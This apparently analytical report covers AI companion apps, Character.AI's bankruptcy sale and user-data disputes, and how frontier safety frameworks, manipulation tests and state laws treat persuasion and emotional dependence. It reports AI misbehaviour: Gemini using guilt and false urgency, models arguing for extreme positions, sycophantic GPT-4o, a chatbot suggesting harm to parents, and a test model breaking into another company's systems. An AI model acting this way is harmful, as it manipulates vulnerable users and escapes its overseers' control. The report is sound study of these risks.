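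The price of Character.ai more than tripled at its bankruptcy auction. The company said on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if the first sale fails.

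The winning bidder for Character.AI appears to be an investment vehicle rather than an AI developer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the bidder's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

In the first week of December, the platform sale and Disney's licence still needed court approval. The court had scheduled a hearing on them for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete both at the end of the month.

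| Buyer | What it gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Non-exclusive licence to the models, both founders and some researchers | Share price implying about $2.5 billion |
| Disney, 2026 | Non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property, and some legal claims | $20 million |
| Disney, 2026 | 66 employees, hired separately | About $180 million over three years |
| Smirks and Pangs, 2026 | App, brand, models and adult users' accounts | More than $32 million |

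Disney set aside more than five times as much for 66 people as Smirks and Pangs bid for the whole platform. Disney's figure covers three years of future work, while the bid also had to allow for the cost of running the platform and the risk of more trouble with regulators. A buyer could value Character.AI's data highly and still refuse to pay much for it, so we can't conclude from the gap that the skill of making a good companion lies in the staff, or that the models and chats are worth little.

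The bid also suggests that this buyer valued the accounts at roughly $1.50 each at most, since the $32 million offered for 21 million accounts also covered the app, brand and models.

### Is it a sale of data?

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. These concern safety as well as data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that they include:

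- effective checks on users' ages
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training on chats beyond what users have agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that cover a user's whole account rather than a single device

The second condition responds to Pennsylvania's May 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI, which Rijo notes was over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The third matters most for the spread of social skill, because it would limit a new owner's use of old conversations to train another product. Those conversations include discussions of users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

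Rijo (2026) found, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the draft contract Character.AI published for buyers in November included none of the nine conditions. In the version that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character.AI did make promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. But those promises expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

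The contract also requires a court order that allows the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent and protects the buyer from claims over conversations before the sale. The order must not impose any duty the buyer hasn't accepted. If the judge adds the states' conditions, Smirks and Pangs could have grounds to withdraw from the sale.

By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Its members objected because Character.AI had told users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They were especially worried about the chats of 2.1 million minors.

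Character.AI replied on 2 December that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would be transferred.

The denial reasonably describes the deal's purpose, since a company can't keep a character going for existing users if it discards everything they have said to it. But the chats would still have a new owner, and the company's statement doesn't rule out training on them. Excluding minors also works only if Character.AI knows which users are minors. The 2.1 million accounts are American ones whose users declared that they were under 18, and the states suspect that other children are recorded as adults. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 21-year-old and no later check corrected the age, those chats would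 move with the rest.

The conversations would stay in a companion app, so a frontier lab could get them only if the new owner later sold or licensed them. There is no sign that it plans to.

Character.AI's conversation records could be useful to a lab. Irvine and colleagues found that Chai's reward model kept improving as they added examples from conversations, up to 24 million. Character.AI's records could supply far more, including years of conversations with the same people, which are hard to collect in an experiment. But a lab would have to buy them from a bankrupt company that 42 attorneys general are watching, and a lab whose own assistant has hundreds of millions of users can collect similar data itself.

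### Conversations that anyone can download

Chai's data are easier to get because the company released about 50 million partial conversations in 2023, when it described its reward model. The conversations are labelled with signs of whether users found the chatbot's replies engaging. Any frontier lab could have downloaded them and trained a similar model, though none is known to have done so.

The labs may not want to train on these conversations, because the chatbot's replies came from models that were small even by 2023 standards. A reward model trained on those replies would learn to avoid the mistakes that weak models make, such as losing track of who is speaking, but would learn much less about choosing between two good replies. Meta did try to predict whether users would reply, but it used data from its own products.

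Character.AI users have also saved and donated about 26,000 of their conversations, which were published in 2023 as a dataset called PIPPA. PygmalionAI, a group of role-play enthusiasts, organised the collection and used the data to help train its Pygmalion 2 models, which it built on Meta's Llama 2.

Character.AI's own model wrote half of the lines in the donated chats, so a new model trained to imitate those lines would pick up some of its manner, such as how it flirts, teases or asks about someone's day. This is probably the clearest case of people copying a companion app's social style, and it required only the chats and a free model. The people who did it were hobbyists who wanted to run their own characters. The frontier labs were involved only indirectly, since Meta had released the model the hobbyists started from.

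### MiniMax and Inflection

MiniMax develops both the companion app Talkie and general-purpose models, so models, data and staff don't have to move between companies. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus showed that Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in most of the company's revenue in 2024 but only about a third in the first nine months of 2025, as its other products grew.

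Talkie therefore helped pay for MiniMax's general models, but probably covered only a small share of the cost. The company was losing far more each year than the app earned, so investors paid for most of the research.

Skills could move from companion apps to mainstream products more easily than money. Engineers who learned from Talkie that session length predicts satisfaction better than the number of turns could quickly apply that lesson to an assistant. MiniMax has described how it trains models for role-play, but it hasn't shown that this work made its general models better at anything. It is at least as likely that better general models improved Talkie.

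Inflection is the closest parallel to Character.AI's deal with Google. It made Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and supportive rather than to do office work. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products. That October, Microsoft relaunched its assistant, Copilot, with a voice and a friendlier manner.

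Inflection's staff plausibly brought Pi's style with them to Microsoft, given the order of events. A shared style would be weaker evidence that the products use the same techniques, because anyone can make a model friendlier with a paragraph of instructions. Microsoft had also been developing its own empathetic chatbot, XiaoIce, since 2014, though it spun XiaoIce off as a separate company in 2020.

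The form of these deals doesn't reveal much about what the buyers wanted. As *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* notes, Amazon had recently made a similar deal with Adept, whose models were meant to operate office software. Large companies were paying for experienced AI researchers in general, some of whom happened to have built companions.

### The labs' models inside companion apps

Models have moved from large developers to companion apps more often than the reverse, and these moves are better documented because the apps' developers sometimes name the models they used. The two models in Chai's first published system were GPT-J, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and GPT-2, from OpenAI.

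Chai's most impressive result also depended on larger companies. Chai beat GPT-3.5 with a blend of three small models. One was Vicuna, which university researchers had made by training Meta's Llama on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, the product the blend was competing against. Another came from PygmalionAI.

Chai could not have beaten GPT-3.5 so cheaply if larger organisations hadn't released their models first, so the result is weaker evidence that niche apps are ahead of the frontier labs.

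Companion apps' dependence on open models affects when they improve, because each new model can make every app better at almost no cost, even if the apps have discovered nothing themselves. It doesn't show who has the greater social skill, since an app can improve on the model it starts from.

A frontier model's behaviour can also reappear in products its developer doesn't control. If a model tends to flatter people, a small company using it may keep the flattery, or train for more of it, after the developer has fixed the problem in its own assistant.

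### Large companies enter the market

xAI is the clearest example of a frontier developer entering the companion market. Ani, one of Grok's companions, had an affection score that rose as users talked to her, much like the relationship levels in Replika, Linky and Paradot. xAI may have copied the idea from companion apps, but dating games had used such scores for decades. There is no public evidence that it bought data or a model from a companion company.

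A product idea is much easier to copy than a trained ability. A rival can see an app's affection score by opening the app, but it would need to know how Chai trained its reward model, or run similar experiments, to reproduce the model's effect on retention.

Meta's engagement-trained characters are a documented case of a large company developing socially skilled AI with no known transfer of models, data or staff from a companion app. Chai's paper was public, however, so Meta's researchers could have read it.

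OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's erotic mode indefinitely, but none of the reported objections was that the company lacked the technical ability to build it. Companion apps may therefore be the first to put sexual conversation with a persuasive, attentive AI into wide use, even if a frontier lab could build a better version, because the lab has decided not to sell it.

### How well the evidence supports each case

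In the table, "documented" means a company statement, court record, published paper or direct news report establishes the point. "Plausible" means the point fits the facts but nobody has shown it, and "unsupported" means there is no public evidence for it.

| Case | Direction | Did the transfer happen? | Did social skill move with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google researchers found Character.AI | Lab to app | Documented | Plausible, since one had led work on a conversational model |
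| Google licenses Character.AI's models and rehires its founders | App to lab | Documented | Plausible, but Google had other reasons to hire them |
| Character.AI adopts open models such as Llama | Large developer to app | Documented | Plausible, though the app added its own training |
| Disney licenses technology and recruits 66 staff | App to entertainment company | Hiring plan documented, licence awaiting court approval | Plausible |
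| Smirks and Pangs buys the app, models and adult accounts | One app owner to another | Awaiting court approval | Plausible if the sale closes, but most of the staff are leaving |
| Frontier labs train on chats from Character.AI or Chai | App to lab | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Hobbyists train on donated Character.AI chats | App to open models | Documented | Plausible, since the models imitate its characters' replies |
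| MiniMax uses lessons from Talkie in its general models | Within one company | Plausible | Plausible |
| Inflection's staff join Microsoft | Maker of a supportive chatbot to large company | Documented | Plausible, given Copilot's later change in manner |
| Chai builds on GPT-J and a model derived from Llama | Outside developers to app | Documented | Plausible, though Chai added its own selection method |
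| xAI takes data, models or training methods from companion apps | App to lab | Unsupported | Unsupported, though it may have copied product ideas |

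## Where evaluations and laws look, and where they should

Companion apps now get a good deal of attention from lawyers but still very little from people who measure what AI can do. Frontier models are tested more, though most of the tests concern opinions and one-off choices rather than attachment.

### What the frontier labs test

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and covers a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It defines "severe" as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

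OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones. It also said that many of the problems needed societal solutions. A lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot would almost certainly not meet the last criterion, because it builds slowly and the person can often recover.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities. None of this commits it to measuring how persuasive a model is before release. In October 2025, six months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, so some testing for attachment now takes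 place outside the framework.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion was no longer even one of the "research categories", which OpenAI uses for risks it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. But the decision to leave it out can reasonably be defended, because persuasion trials have found effects that mostly fade within months, and the field experiment by Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument did very little. The framework is meant for catastrophes, so leaving persuasion out doesn't have to mean that its harm is trivial.

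A less noticed change matters more for social skill. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler complained that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under a footnote in the framework, a model fine-tuned from one that has already passed ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Yet post-training alone can make a model much more persuasive, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed. Nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter people.

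OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons: the company's Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability, and an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Neither is a reason to bring persuasion back into the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version when explaining how the company had assessed the model.

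The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI brings the subject back by listing harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this code and a Californian law. The framework sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

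Monitoring is better suited to detecting influence operations than attachment to a chatbot. In an influence operation, many accounts may post similar messages at once, while a user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot looks much like a satisfied customer.

The code also covers only models above a certain scale, so a companion company that runs an 8-billion-parameter model would not have to follow it. The EU's AI Act separately bans some manipulative techniques regardless of model size, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

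Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause harm on a severe scale. Google calls this exploratory and treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to manipulate other people. A companion app trained to keep its own customers talking doesn't fit that description well, because nobody is misusing it.

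### Google's test, and one from FAR.AI

When Google announced the threshold, it said it had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes these tests. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards that argued for one side.

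The researchers instructed some versions of Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, and gave others only a goal. Afterwards, participants could commit some of their bonus payment to their choice, for example by giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers told participants that the supplements did not exist.

In the policy experiments, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. A tester who ranked them by counting tactics would have misjudged their persuasiveness. Frequency was also a poor guide to effect in the farewell audit, where hinting at something left unsaid was one of the rarer tactics but kept people talking longest.

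Results also depended on the subject and the country. Both versions of Gemini beat the cards at getting people to stake money on an investment, but neither detectably beat them for donations or supplements. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. This is a reason not to use any of these tests to judge a companion app, where the important decisions are whether to keep using it, pay for it or confide in it.

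FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures whether a model will try to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for positions ranging from harmless opinions about dessert to support for terrorism and child abuse. In their earlier tests, frontier models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade somebody else to commit one.

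By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, and to about 25% when they let the model reason for longer. The rate had also risen and fallen from one Gemini release to the next, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

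In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google agreed that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that the test had too few participants to tell whether the increase was real. They think the model probably was more effective. That is a guess, given the wide margins of error, but finding no evidence in such a small test isn't reassuring either.

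A test of willingness is cheap enough to run on every companion app. But it would mostly show whether an app refuses outrageous requests, such as arguing for terrorism, and companions can usually harm someone without doing anything so extreme. The UK AI Security Institute has done more relevant work by taking part in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, though that trial used a modified Llama rather than a product on sale.

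### Who is watching the companion apps?

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI was the only one whose main business was companions. The others were Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, so the inquiry did not cover Replika, Chai or Talkie. An order of this kind doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

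Two Texas families sued Character.AI, accusing it of psychologically abusing their children, aged 11 and 17, in part because a chatbot allegedly suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Courts treated the chatbot as a product rather than protected speech, according to Axios, and the company settled multiple lawsuits from families in January 2026.

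That distinction could eventually help testers, because if a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can argue that its design is defective and demand documents about how the company trained it. But settlements usually keep those documents out of public view.

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, who called this a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would check ages. She also objected that the ban did not address the design features that make people dependent, which affect adults too.

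The ban's future is uncertain because the company is in bankruptcy, and its proposed buyer has promised nothing about safety once the sale closes.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. As passed, both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, while California requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors.

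Other states may follow, since lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced chatbot bills in the past two years. Most of these bills concern disclosure rather than manipulative design, according to *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026). Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users know they're talking to AI, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues supports this. People who were told that their partner was an AI felt somewhat less close to it, but their closeness still grew during the conversation.

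China has gone furthest. Since 15 July 2026, its rules have banned AI tools that "induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage users' real relationships, and have restricted romantic relationships between AI and children. TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* reports that the rules also require safety evaluations of companion chatbots. This requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to capability testing. Chinese regulators could soon know more about companion apps than anyone in the West if the evaluations follow users over time, but they will learn little about attachment from evaluations that only check for banned content.

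A company with a famous app and young American users can expect lawsuits and subpoenas, but one with a small app and mostly adult users may escape notice. A court can also establish that a company failed to protect a child without anyone finding out how persuasive its chatbot is compared with ChatGPT.

### What a useful test would measure

Testers usually work with a bare model, because they can rerun the same prompts on the same version later and compare the results. A companion app's customers use a model combined with a character's instructions, memories, notifications and perhaps a reward model that picks the character's replies.

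The reward model alone can make a test of the bare model badly misleading. Suppose a model writes a clingy answer to 10% of goodbyes, and the app generates N candidate replies and always sends a clingy one if it has one. The share of goodbyes that get a clingy answer is then

1 − 0.9^N

which is 34% for four candidates and 81% for sixteen. A test of the model alone would report 10%.

Testing the app itself would catch this, but companies change their apps without notice and show different versions to different people, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the result. Testing the app also can't show what caused the behaviour. Running the same model inside and outside the app would be the most informative comparison, but only the company can arrange that.

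Running an evaluation for longer is the most expensive choice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost much of their advantage in engagement over four weeks, while sadness at parting grew. A single session would have missed this attachment and shown only the chatbots' initial appeal. If all 2,028 participants completed 20 conversations of about seven and a half minutes, they talked for roughly 5,000 hours, compared with 250 hours for one conversation each. At £10 an hour, that would cost about £50,000 instead of £2,500. The longer trial also takes a month, and the developer may replace the model in that time.

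Simulated users would be much cheaper, but Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. A sensible compromise would be a short test of every release and a long trial of one or two widely used products each year.

Then there is the question of what to count. Political opinions are convenient because researchers already have good methods for measuring them, but changing an opinion and getting someone to act appear to be largely separate skills. For a companion app, three outcomes matter more:

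- **Staying.** Researchers can count the messages people send after saying goodbye, and whether they come back a month later.
- **Paying.** They can give participants a few pounds to keep or spend on an upgrade, much as Google DeepMind did with its invented supplements.
- **Disclosing.** They can compare how many private facts people tell a warm character and a plain questionnaire that asks the same things.

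People also stay, pay and confide because they're enjoying themselves, so researchers should ask participants a day or a week later whether they regret doing so. The disclosure test also leaves researchers holding people's secrets. They could reduce that risk by recording only the type of fact disclosed, such as "health" or "debt", and deleting the conversation.

Some of the most useful evidence requires no human participants. If a company uses a reward model, an auditor could test that model on a few thousand pairs of replies, in which one reply lets the user go to bed and the other gives them a reason to stay up. A model that consistently scores the second reply higher will push the app towards keeping people awake, whatever the company's stated policy. Chai's experiments showed that it matters what a reward model is trained to predict, since predicting replies mainly lengthened conversations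 while predicting regenerations mainly improved retention.

This audit works only if the company hands over its reward model, and it shows which way training pushes the AI rather than how users respond. It would also miss companies that train on human annotators' preferences, unless those companies disclosed the annotators' instructions.

Testers could study small apps without the developers' cooperation by imitating them. They could give a small team an open model, a fixed budget and a few weeks, then measure how much more persuasive or harder to leave the model becomes. Hackenburg and colleagues in effect did this for politics when they made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. No comparable experiment exists for attachment. However, the team would be building a manipulative chatbot on purpose, and describing a successful method in full would help others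 copy it.

### How much stronger must a companion's effect be?

In the UK survey, general-purpose assistants had 68 users seeking companionship or emotional support for every 5 on dedicated companions. If total influence is the number of users multiplied by the average effect on each, the two kinds of product have equal influence when

68 × (effect per assistant user) = 5 × (effect per companion user)

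A companion would therefore need 68 / 5 = 13.6 times the effect on each user to match the assistants' total. No trial reviewed above found a difference that large between chatbots.

But the calculation gives equal weight to someone who once asked ChatGPT about a break-up and someone who talks to a character every night. The next table adjusts for time spent, using estimates by Qian and colleagues, and then for two other differences, using invented figures.

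| What the calculation counts | Assistants | Companion apps | Effect a companion needs to match the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 68 | 5 | 13.6 times as much per user |
| Minutes a month, if all companions are mixed-use | 7–16 each | 96 each | 1.0 to 2.3 times as much per minute |
| Minutes a month, if all companions are romantic or sexual | 7–16 each | 15 each | 6 to 15 times as much per minute |
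| Attempts to influence the user (invented) | 1 in 20 conversations | 1 in 2 conversations | 1.4 times as much per attempt |
| Vulnerable users (invented) | 5% | 20% | 3.4 times as much per vulnerable user |

Accounting for time spent removes most of the difference for apps like Character.AI. To make up the rest, a minute with a companion would need at most about twice the effect of a minute spent seeking company from an assistant. The adjustment removes much less of the difference for romantic and sexual services, whose visitors seldom return.

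The row on attempts assumes that users of both products have the same number of conversations. If so, a companion that tries to influence people ten times as often needs only slightly more effective tactics. The real ratio is unknown because the farewell audit left out general-purpose assistants.

Vulnerability matters because many harms may fall on a small number of people. In a US and UK survey cited by Axios, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34, the most attached age group, felt an emotional bond with one. If serious harm requires such a bond, the number of people who have bonded with each type of product matters far more than the number who have tried it.

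How harm increases with time spent could change the answer. If it rises with the square of time, so that doubling someone's use quadruples the harm, companions like Character.AI would match the assistants' total with less than half the effect, and perhaps with less than a tenth. This rough estimate uses average times, so it ignores the heaviest users of both kinds of product. Some of them, like Vera, use a general-purpose assistant. Nobody knows whether harm rises this way, which is another reason to run longer trials.

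### Frontier models, companion apps or both

These numbers are part of the case for keeping most tests on frontier models. When an effect is small for each person but reaches many people, such as a slight political bias, the product with the most users matters most. Frontier models also seem to be the most persuasive that researchers have measured, so they are the best guide to what a determined propagandist could do. Companion companies often build on models from larger developers, so one test can cover many products.

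A weakness in that last argument is that apps change the tested models they build on, and nobody repeats the tests. After the original developer has finished its checks, a company can add a possessive character, months of memory and a reward model for engagement. The developer's results would still be accurate for its own product but might not apply to the app.

Another reason to move some testing from frontier models to companion apps is that researchers usually learn more from the first test of a product than from the tenth. They have measured the political persuasiveness of dozens of general models but, as far as published work shows, of no real companion app. Even a rough test would show whether Replika changes opinions more or less than ChatGPT does, which another trial of frontier models can't.

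Testers should look for political persuasion mainly in frontier models and the assistants built on them. Tests of whether products keep users from leaving, get them to spend money or make them emotionally dependent should include the most heavily used companion apps. They should also cover general-purpose assistants, which may have more users at risk. A cheap way to start would be to say goodbye a few hundred times to each of the leading assistants and companion apps, then run a four-week trial on the products with the worst results.

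### Access, consent and age

Researchers can test a frontier model through a paid developer service, usually with a version number that lets others repeat the work. Most companion apps have no such service, so researchers have to use the app itself. Its terms may forbid automated accounts, and a company that dislikes the findings can close the researchers' accounts. Regulators could solve this by requiring large companion companies to give approved researchers access, but none of the American measures described above does so.

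Informed consent is harder to get in studies of manipulation than in most research, because warning people about a tactic may weaken it. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore deceived participants about some details, with an ethics committee's oversight, then explained the deception in a video and checked their understanding with a quiz. This seems acceptable when the worst outcome is losing a small bonus, but secretly making a lonely person's AI companion more demanding for a month would be much harder to justify. Researchers could instead randomly give some existing users a version that doesn't pressure them to stay when they say goodbye, and measure whether they end up better off.

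Age limits on experiments leave the largest gap in the evidence. Much of the legal concern is about children, but the experiments on persuasion and attachment mostly recruited adults, and few ethics committees would let researchers expose a 14-year-old to a manipulative companion. Testers can pose as children to see how an app behaves. A reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism did this with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it kept flirting after the reporter claimed to be a child, according to Nolan. Such tests can show that an app is unsafe for children, but not how strongly it affects them.

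Bans may also make the remaining young users harder to study. A teenager who lies about their age to keep talking to a character appears in the company's records as an adult, and is unlikely to give their real age in a survey.
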